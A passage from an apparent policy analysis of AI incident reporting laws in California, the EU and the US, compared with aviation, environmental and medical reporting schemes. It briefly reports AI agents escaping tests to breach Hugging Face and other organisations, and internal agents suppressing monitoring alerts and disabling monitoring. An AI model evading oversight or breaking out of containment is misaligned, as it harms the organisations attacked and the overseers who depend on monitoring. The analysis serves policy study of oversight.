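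In California, only the attorney general can compel companies to answer questions, using general investigative powers to issue subpoenas. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty for failing to report, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. Cal OES can choose whether to forward a report to the attorney general, and it doesn't have to tell the developer what it concluded.

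Cal OES's first annual summary is due in 2027, though the statute doesn't give a date within the year. It covers the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the last summary, so an incident still awaiting review could be left out until the following year. Cal OES sends the summary to the Legislature and the governor, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It doesn't have to state how many reports led to action.

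Cal OES doesn't seem to have published a count of filings yet, and its online description of the reporting portal doesn't include one. Developers may well have filed none, given how few incidents meet the definition.

### OpenAI's notice to the AI Office

The closest to a complete example comes from the EU. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic supplied documents about the three organisations its models had broken into. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a European news report, says the Office judged both sets of documents insufficient and sent the companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

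That is roughly how a first notice should work, since the authority received a thin report and asked for more, but the process has been slow. OpenAI had filed its notice by 8 September, when *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) discussed it. The Commission sent its requests in October. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had asked, among other things, whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. The Code of Practice expects an initial report to identify who suffered the harm, yet this basic fact was missing almost three months after the breach.

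People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far, so earlier press reports of an EU investigation presumably referred to those requests.

It is also unclear how much the Commission can do. The Act exempts research, and in both cases the agents were taking part in tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round the exemption by treating the breaches as evidence that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The AI Office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, after the breaches, which may give the companies another argument.

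Commentators also disagree about whether OpenAI had to file a report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to report the breach. If Hennis is right, the only EU notice known to have led to questions was voluntary.

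The Office also learns of incidents without a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the Commission knew about it and was in contact with the company. Informal contact may be the quickest way to get the facts. But if the Office never says whether OpenAI should have reported the incident, other developers will reasonably conclude that reporting such incidents is optional.

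### American investigations that started without a report

In the United States, the most forceful actions do not appear, from public information, to have resulted from the new reporting laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, after Cal OES had decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November it sued the company, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

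California alleges that OpenAI, when questioned, admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests, but had made only 27 of these incidents public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and "lost control" could cover anything from a serious escape to a minor lapse. Even so, investigators who could demand answers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public had.

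According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. This behavior comes close to the deception category in California's law. Filings are confidential, so the public can't find out whether OpenAI reported it.

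The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, meaning interference with rights shared by the community. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be about $400,000, less than half the maximum for one unreported incident under SB 53. A court might count violations quite differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. The state also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and, most important for safety, court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices.

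OpenAI objects that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It cites its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published since the breach.

Fifteen other states responded to the same public disclosures by demanding answers from OpenAI, though most of them presumably have no AI reporting law of their own. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company had "released" the experimental model, although the agents were running in an internal test. A short official report might have prevented that mistake.

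It is less clear what prompted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports surfaced a day before Bonta's office announced its subpoena that the commission was likely to escalate a probe into OpenAI and other developers. None of the AI laws sends incident reports to the FTC. Its general power over unfair or deceptive practices lets it investigate whether a company misled consumers, which is a different question from why an agent broke out of a test.

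### From triage to repair

If many reports start to arrive, someone will have to decide which ones deserve attention. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* lists triage among the first decisions California has to get right, along with which companies to cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. It describes SB 53 as relying on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims.

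On that logic, Cal OES should look for reports that contradict what a company has already told the state, as well as those describing the most harm. The state may learn more from a small incident in which a published safeguard failed than from a larger one with a familiar cause. The office can fairly easily notice such contradictions because large developers submit summaries of their internal risk assessments through the same portal. It would find it harder to judge severity from a form with four items. Carnegie also wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

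GovAI focuses on the steps after triage and recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which neither the EU nor California now requires. It argues that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. The Hugging Face case supports this argument, since OpenAI's terms kept METR and Redwood Research from examining how well the company had responded. An investigator with legal powers could have started with the warning signs that staff saw in May and June.

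GovAI also wants the rules to specify which data developers must preserve. For an agent, this would presumably include transcripts, records of the tools it used, and the exact version of the model. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. The AI Act's rule on preserving evidence covers only high-risk systems and doesn't specify what developers must keep. Technical standards are no more developed, and NIST lists monitoring and evidence collection among its areas for future work.

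A related recommendation is to develop more reliable ways to establish whose agent did something. For four days after announcing its breach, Hugging Face did not know whose agent was responsible.

GovAI also suggests piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. Finally, it would require developers to plan fixes for what failed. Authorities would check that the changes happened and make sure the lessons reached the rest of the industry. Checking matters because a company can sincerely but wrongly believe it has fixed a problem. Only days before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had closed the gaps it knew about. An outsider might also have missed the remaining gaps, but might have asked who else at the company had noticed something odd.

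California may be moving towards more outside scrutiny. On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November his office released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

### Letting an agency order changes

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), the emergency-warning proposal discussed earlier, goes further than GovAI. It would let a US government agency respond to an incident by ordering security changes from every relevant developer, including the one that reported it.

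Before a model's public release, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger. The developer might claim, for example, that the system can't help a technically skilled user with no cybersecurity training find and exploit a vulnerability. Any event that weakens such a claim is an incident, even if nobody has been harmed, and the developer must notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency may then coordinate an emergency response. Afterwards it investigates the cause, with extensive access to query the model, some access to its internals, and access to the relevant documents. Any changes it orders must be based on that investigation.

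This definition of an incident is easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the developer has already written down what should not happen. But it gives developers a reason to be vague, so the agency would need a way to reject a case in which the developer claims too little.

Ortega bases the proposal on the US regimes for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. In aviation, though, one body investigates accidents and another makes the rules, while Ortega would give both jobs to a single agency. The proposal also covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would have missed the Hugging Face breach, which came from an internal test. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, and after the summer of 2026 it would be odd to leave internal use out.

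The proposal's best feature is the power to bind every developer. Competitors may have had the same software flaw that let OpenAI's agents escape, and a plan that fixes it at OpenAI won't fix it elsewhere unless someone requires the other developers to act too.

The usual objection to an outside agency is that it will order the wrong thing. An agency acting on Anthropic's incomplete July account of its intrusions, for example, might have imposed configuration checks on the whole industry and missed the problems with the model itself. This risk is a reason for an agency to specify results, such as agents that can't reach the internet from a closed test, and leave the method to engineers. It is a weaker reason to have no agency. California's lawsuit asks a judge to direct how OpenAI runs its business, but a court probably knows less about containing agents than a specialist regulator would,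 and its orders would bind only OpenAI.

Expertise is the harder problem. An emergency office can hire experts, and one of the Carnegie report's writers has joined Cal OES, but another has since gone to Anthropic and a member of the report's advisory group has gone to OpenAI. The state will often lose such people to AI companies. It could instead commission outside investigators, as OpenAI did voluntarily, though few organisations can do the work and they rely partly on developers for access to models. Bonta's office got the figure of 80 incidents from OpenAI, so lawyers with a subpoena can find out a fair amount, but working out why those incidents happened takes people who understand the models.

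Confidentiality keeps unpatched vulnerabilities from becoming public and probably makes reports more candid, but it also makes it hard to check what authorities do with the reports, or whether they do anything at all. Cal OES could publish how many reports it received, how long it took to review them and how many it passed on without exposing trade secrets.

### How little the record shows

California's reporting duty has been in force for eleven months, and the AI Office's enforcement powers for four months. No authority is publicly known to have completed the full process of receiving a report, establishing the cause, ordering a repair and checking that it worked. So there is no evidence yet on whether handling reports this way makes AI systems safer, or whether the AI Office will use its stronger powers once it has finished asking questions.

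A lack of filings also cannot show whether reportable incidents are rare or companies fail to report them. California's first summary may help a little. If it shows no reports for a year in which OpenAI alone acknowledged more than 80 losses of control, the most likely explanation will be the state's narrow definition of a reportable incident, though the summary could not rule out that some companies failed to file required reports.

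## Whether a report may be used against the company that files it

When California sued OpenAI in November, its complaint cited the company's own disclosure, published about six weeks earlier, that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers' lawyers have probably noticed that the disclosure was used against the company.

Hoefer points out that the facts most useful for preventing the next incident are also evidence of fault. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an alert about messages between agents and decided not to stop the test. This may be the most useful fact in the Hugging Face affair for another developer, because it shows how a competent team dismisses a warning. A plaintiff would use it to show that OpenAI had notice.

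### Four kinds of protection

Legislators can soften this dilemma by limiting what others may do with a report. "Safe harbour" can mean several different limits.

| Protection | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Keeps the report from journalists, competitors and the public | The authority can still act on what it reads |
| Immunity from penalties | Stops an authority from punishing the conduct reported | Private lawsuits and other authorities, unless the law covers them too |
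| Reduced penalties | Lowers the fine for a company that comes forward | The rest of the fine, and private lawsuits |
| Inadmissibility | Keeps the report out of evidence in court | Proof of the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses |

The AI reporting laws mostly keep reports confidential but don't bar their use against the company that files them. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but Cal OES can forward them to the attorney general, who can sue the company.

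The 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure goes further. It keeps a company's report to CISA out of evidence, along with any document the company created solely to prepare it. It also bars federal, state and local authorities from using information they obtained only through the report to punish the company, with an exception for regulators that accept the same report under their own rules. The law does not protect the original logs and emails. If a hospital reports that it never changed a default password, a patient's lawyer can't show the jury the report but can question the person who set up the system. Reporting therefore makes little difference to the hospital's legal position, which seems about right.

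Environmental regulators have long reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations. Under its audit policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and fixes it. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

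### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The best-known safe harbour is in American aviation. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976.

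Suppose a pilot drifts away from the altitude that air traffic control assigned.

1. The pilot sends NASA an account of what happened, with a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the account and may telephone the pilot with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and removes anything in the account that could identify the people involved.
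4. If the report reveals an urgent danger, NASA sends an anonymous alert to whoever can fix it. The account may also go into a public database that researchers and airlines can search.
5. If the FAA learns of the error some other way, such as from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. The pilot then produces the strip as proof of filing, and the FAA imposes no fine or suspension.

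The FAA may not use the pilot's report in an enforcement case, and if it builds a case from other evidence, it waives the penalty.

The waiver applies only if the pilot files within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot became or should have become aware of it. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not reveal a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. None of the AI deadlines runs from the date when the filer should have become aware of an incident. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of those, with names attached, to accident investigators or the Department of Justice.

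NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Separately, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents, which typically number fewer than 2,000 a year in US civil aviation, and of a short list of serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Notifying the NTSB does not entitle the operator to a waiver of penalties. The NTSB investigates and publishes a probable cause, but it cannot fine anyone, and federal law bars the use of its reports on causes in lawsuits for damages.

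American aviation rules treat small errors leniently but impose a strict duty to report disasters, while the state AI laws impose only the strict duty.

### What happened when protection changed

NASA's two million reports show that people will use a protected channel, but not how many would have reported without the protection. Places where the rules changed provide some evidence on that.

Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who let two aircraft get too close risked punishment if they reported it, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom-of-information law. That year parliament made reporting both compulsory and confidential. It also gave immunity to anyone who reported within 72 hours, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, states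 that air traffic control reports rose as a result from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year after the change.

Growth in air traffic cannot explain a sixtyfold increase in one year. But Denmark introduced the duty, the confidentiality and the immunity together, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed. Many of the new reports may also have described minor events that people would not previously have reported. The figures also cannot show whether flying became safer, because the earlier 15 reports a year were too few to establish how often things had been going wrong. The EU has since adopted a similar combination in a 2014 regulation, which requires aviation staff to report certain events within 72 hours and protects them unless they acted wilfully or with extreme disregard for an obvious risk.

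Michal Tamuz, who studies how organisations learn from danger, examined changes in American reporting in work that includes *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987) and *Learning Disabilities for Regulators* (2001). In one case, the FAA offered immunity for reporting near collisions in the air from 1968 until the end of 1971. Reports rose during the offer and fell after it ended. This is better evidence than Denmark's, because a general trend towards openness would explain the rise but not the fall. However, the figures count reports rather than near collisions, and pilots may also have responded to the publicity around the programme.

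The other change came in the 1980s, when the FAA installed software, nicknamed the "snitch patch", that automatically detected when controllers had let aircraft get too close. Tamuz found that voluntary reporting increased under this surveillance, possibly because people who expected to be caught wanted the waiver. An analyst who didn't know about the software might have concluded that mistakes were becoming more common. NASA warns that its totals are only a minimum, so 800 reports of one kind of error mean that at least 800 such errors happened.

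Bird strikes offer an indirect comparison. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Errors by pilots and controllers are probably reported at a much lower rate, and one likely reason is that nobody is blamed for a bird strike.

Most of this evidence concerns individuals. The best evidence about companies comes from the EPA's audit policy. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose their own violations if they had recently been inspected or subject to another enforcement measure, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and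 environmental performance. Those improvements are closer to the outcome that matters than any count of reports. But managers who were already planning to clean up may have been the most likely to disclose, so the disclosure may not have caused the improvement.

The studies are fairly consistent with one another. Protecting those who report leads to more reports, and so does a real chance of getting caught. It is much less certain that more reports lead to fewer accidents.

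### The White House changes course

In October 2026 the White House told developers that they had to disclose incidents. A few days later, Eastland (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. But according to an unnamed official's account on the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026), officials of the White House task force told federal agencies on 12 November that the standards for opening a case over a cyber incident might be out of date and were discouraging companies from sharing what they knew. They urged the agencies to cap liability for the next 12 months or longer.

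Accounts of the meeting differ on whom this would protect. The account on JRJ describes AI companies that report major incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026), which retells a Reuters report, describes a discussion about operators of banks, energy systems and emergency services that report vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks. A newsletter from the think tank CSIS, which appears in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), also refers to companies affected by AI-driven attacks. A victim such as Hugging Face would fit CSIS's description, but OpenAI, whose agents did the damage, might benefit only under the version on JRJ.

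On 7 December, the White House followed up with a memo telling agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026), the memo also covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies would still have to fix the flaws they report.

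The memo asks agencies for proposals, so it doesn't itself protect anyone. It is also about cybersecurity. Sending the police a false tip or filing visa applications nobody wanted is not a cyber incident in any ordinary sense, so a developer whose model did either would probably gain nothing from the memo.

A president can ask federal agencies to hold back, but the memo does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not stop California's lawsuit. Protection that depends on an agency's restraint can also end with the next administration, and a lawsuit over a serious incident may take years. The Federal Trade Commission's treatment of the developers it is already investigating will be an early sign of how much protection the policy offers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the task force and attended the November meeting.

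The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers firmer protection for a slightly different activity. It shields companies from liability for sharing technical signs of a threat, such as the address of a server that attackers are using. The act is due to expire on 11 December. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups asked Congress in early November to extend the protection. Renewal would help companies warn each other about attackers, but it would do little for a company that has to explain its own mistake.

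### Pilots and companies

People who cite aviation as a model for AI usually mean NASA's reporting scheme, which mainly protects individuals. A pilot who reports an error keeps their licence and livelihood, and the error was usually a lapse they had no wish to repeat. An AI law would protect a company, which chose its safeguards and how much to spend on them, and may have profited from spending less.

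Anonymity would also be much harder to provide for AI companies than for pilots. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only six companies signed the White House accord. Readers could still tell who was involved in the Hugging Face breach if an account of it left out the names.

Aviation also has an independent investigator, the NTSB. When an error leads to a crash, the pilot's protection ends and the NTSB begins its own inquiry, using evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's candour, such as wreckage and flight recorders. No equivalent body exists for AI. In September Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Until such a board exists, a developer's protected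 report may be the only account of an incident available outside the company, and it would be hard to check whether the report was honest enough to deserve protection.

A scheme closer to NASA's would protect the engineers. The person on call on 27 June could explain to a neutral body why the alert looked harmless, without fear of dismissal. California's law provides some of this protection by forbidding developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. But an employer with good logs could often work out who wrote a report, even with the name removed.

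Aviation has a scheme for companies too. Under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, an airline avoids a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation at once and carries out a lasting fix. This resembles what AI companies would want, but the programme had a well-known failure at Southwest Airlines. In March 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without compulsory inspections for fuselage cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, and the airline kept flying the aircraft for several days before it had inspected them all. Some had cracks. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress in 2008, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the local FAA office had repeatedly accepted disclosures from the airline without making sure that it had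 solved the underlying problem.

Southwest might not have come forward without the programme, so the case doesn't show that protecting companies is a mistake. The FAA's error was to treat the disclosure as if it needed no follow-up.

### How much protection candour needs

Supporters of immunity argue that an authority gives up very little by offering it, because the authority can't punish an incident it never hears about. This is a good argument when incidents are hard to detect, as they are inside a developer's own network. Opponents reply that a company has less reason to prevent an incident if it can avoid any penalty by reporting it.

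An example with invented numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $100 million in penalties and damages if it came out, and there is a 10% chance of it coming out without a report. If the developer hides the incident and it comes out anyway, the developer also pays a $1 million fine, California's maximum for a single violation. Staying silent then costs $10.1 million on average (10% of $101 million), while reporting costs the full $100 million, so on cost alone the developer would stay silent.

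Complete immunity gets the developer to report, but it also cuts the expected cost of an incident from $10.1 million to zero, so the developer has less reason to avoid one. If the law instead imposes a $10 million penalty on companies that report, reporting is still slightly cheaper than silence, and an incident costs the developer almost as much as before. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows more generally that a penalty for self-reported violations set at or just below the expected cost of silence leads violators to report without weakening deterrence, which favours reduced penalties over immunity.

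The size of the discount needed depends on the chance of discovery and the fine for hiding an incident. If monitoring or outside audits raised the chance of discovery to 60%, the expected cost of silence would be $60.6 million, and a discount of about 40% would be enough. If the chance stayed at 10% but the fine for hiding an incident were $900 million, the expected cost of silence would be $100 million, and the developer would need hardly any discount. California's $1 million fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of silence in this example. A state that finds companies unwilling to report could therefore raise that fine before offering immunity.

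The calculation depends on a chance of discovery that nobody knows, and it leaves out harms from reporting that no government can prevent, such as bad publicity and lost customers. It also assumes that the developer already knows about the incident. The best argument for protection may be that it makes looking for incidents less risky. A developer that expected to pay $100 million for each incident it found might not search its transcripts as widely as Anthropic did. The EPA's policy addresses this by giving a smaller discount, 75%, to companies that find a violation without systematic checks.

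Any discount should apply to penalties and not to compensation, because Hugging Face never agreed to give up its claims so that OpenAI would be more forthcoming. Given the Southwest case, it would also be sensible to withdraw the discount from a company that reports a fault and then fails to fix it.

GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours suits the current evidence. But with so few developers taking part, a rise in reports would be hard to interpret, because one new monitoring tool could cause it. The share of incidents that companies report would be a better measure. Stan reported that the six companies in the accord have promised to hire outside auditors. Those auditors could search a sample of each developer's logs and count how many of the incidents they found had been reported to the authority.

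## Missing and late reports: evidence from medicine

Checking a sample of AI developers' logs against the reports they filed would be new, but medical researchers have made this kind of comparison for decades. They have found that most harm to patients is never reported to the systems meant to record it. Medical device makers have also missed their legal deadline for filing reports hundreds of thousands of times.

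### Measuring what nobody reported

To find out how many harms go unreported, researchers need a second count from a source that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as patients' medical records. They then check whether each harm in the records also appears in the reporting system.

Suppose reviewers read the records of 200 patients and find 20 harms. The hospital's reporting system holds 12 reports of harm to the same patients, and three match harms the reviewers found. The reporting rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%, so the under-reporting rate is 85%. Dividing all 12 reports by the 20 harms would overstate the reporting rate at 60%, because nine of the reports concern other events.

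Those nine reports also show that the reviewers missed some harms. They found only three of the 12 that staff reported, or a quarter. If staff and reviewers notice harms independently, the reviewers probably found about a quarter of all harms, which puts the true total near 80. Staff reported 12 of those 80, which is again 15%, so an incomplete count can still give the right rate. In practice the two groups' findings are not quite independent, because an obvious harm is more likely both to appear in the records and to prompt a report. This method therefore probably overstates the reporting rate.

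Researchers can compare rates when individual events can't be matched. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) compared the number of reactions to two eye medicines reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number per 10,000 doses in a study that actively followed patients.

### Drug reactions

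The most quoted figure comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), which pooled 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study searched intensively for drug reactions, and its findings could be compared with the reports that reached a local, regional or national scheme. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

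The 94% figure is the median of studies that used very different methods, and intensive searches also find mild rashes and upset stomachs that a regulator may not much want to hear about. It therefore does not mean that 94% of all drug reactions go unreported. But under-reporting was only somewhat lower for serious reactions, with a median of 85% across 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

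Later figures for individual reactions vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. A single centre may not represent a whole country, but this result suggests that low reporting rates are not inevitable.

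Nobody seems to have repeated the pooled estimate since. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (2026) still describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown and relies on a 2006 estimate that 5% to 10% of reactions get reported.

### Harm in hospitals

Drug-reaction schemes ask busy doctors to write to an outside body, but hospitals also have their own internal reporting systems. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) tested how well these systems capture harm to patients. It took a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, doctors reviewed the 420 cases that looked suspicious, and they found 302 harms.

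HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) then asked the hospitals about these harms and received answers on 293 of them. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured 40, or about 14%. Staff had reported two of the 18 most serious harms, those that killed or permanently disabled the patient. The true reporting rate may be a little higher, since the hospitals answered two years after the events and may have lost records or been reluctant to hand them over.

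All of the hospitals had a reporting system. Administrators at 34 of them told HHS OIG that they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of those 34 hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. Staff reported every patient fall, which hospitals often train them to do. They reported only one of 17 catheter-related harms, which are so common that people stop seeing them as incidents.

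A follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), looked at patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harms (35%) and missed 49%, and HHS OIG could not determine whether they had captured the other 16%. The 49% is not directly comparable with the earlier finding that hospitals missed 86%, because the follow-up also counted as captured the harms that hospitals found by means other than staff reports. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured harms, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. So hospitals may have become better at looking for harm without their staff reporting much more of it.

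Severity again made no difference to whether a hospital captured a harm. This counts against the hope that people will at least report the worst cases.

### When the law requires a report

*Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured harms to an outside authority, and that hospitals reported five. State rules covered eight of the 15, and hospitals reported one of those eight. Two of the seven they did not report had contributed to a patient's death. An earlier study by the same office found that hospitals had reported three of the 35 harms that states required them to report.

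Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate. Still, the hospitals already had records of these harms in their own systems, and the federal duty carried a penalty, since a hospital that does not routinely report certain infections can lose 1% of its Medicare payments. Confusion about the criteria was part of the problem. One hospital did not report an infection because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers concluded that it had developed more than three days after admission. A frontier developer has no statutory definition to use when deciding whether an agent's behaviour amounts to a "loss of control".

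Hospitals reported a higher share of the harms they were required to report (five of 15) than of other harms (seven of 79). The two groups included different kinds of harm, so the requirement may not explain the whole gap, but it probably had some effect.

### Device manufacturers and the 30-day deadline

Under US rules, a device manufacturer normally has 30 days to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that its device malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It has five working days for certain high-risk events. Manufacturers send more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's public database, known as MAUDE.

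Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, measured how well companies kept to the deadline. They examined all initial manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, about 4.4 million from 3,028 companies. For each report, they compared the date the company said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

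| Time between notice and report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* opens with a figure of more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline. That total seems to include reports without usable dates, and nobody knows whether those were late. Of the reports with usable dates, 600,497 (16%) were late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. The late share of reports with usable dates was 22.4% for the highest-risk class of devices and 6.9% for the lowest.

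Three companies, Becton Dickinson, Medtronic and Dentsply, accounted for 54.8% of late reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor's punctual reports arrived steadily throughout the period, but all of its late reports, 7% of the total across all devices, arrived in the month its maker announced a recall. Everhart told Schneider that the FDA apparently "can't really stop it until after it happens".

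The researchers could not determine why companies were late. Some may have held back bad news and others may have been checking facts, but the rules excuse neither. The researchers also could not count reports that companies never filed. They relied on the companies' own dates for when they learned of an event, so a late report could appear on time if the company entered a date later than the true one.

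No one seems to have repeated the device study yet, but an older study covers drugs. In *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events*, Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) found that about 10% of manufacturers' reports of these events missed a 15-day deadline. California's deadline for AI is also 15 days.

To meet their duty, manufacturers also depend on reports from people who are not required to make them. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving devices, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and nurses. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys in which about 45% of health professionals had come across harm involving a device and about 17% had ever reported any. If a surgeon replaces a jammed stapler without reporting it, the manufacturer may never learn of the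 jam, in which case its 30-day reporting deadline never starts to run.

### Summary reports outside the public database

For about two decades, the FDA kept many device reports out of public view. Its alternative summary reporting programme let some manufacturers bundle familiar kinds of injuries and malfunctions instead of describing each one in MAUDE. The FDA kept these bundles in an internal database. The law firm Colligan Law describes them as brief quarterly summaries with non-specific information.

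There was a sensible reason for this, since an analyst learns little from the thousandth report of the same known failure. But surgeons and hospitals were using MAUDE, the public database, to judge whether a device was safe. Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016. In 2016 alone, nearly 10,000 malfunction reports about surgical staplers went into the internal database, while the public one received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, so a surgeon who checked it that year would have concluded that staplers rarely failed.

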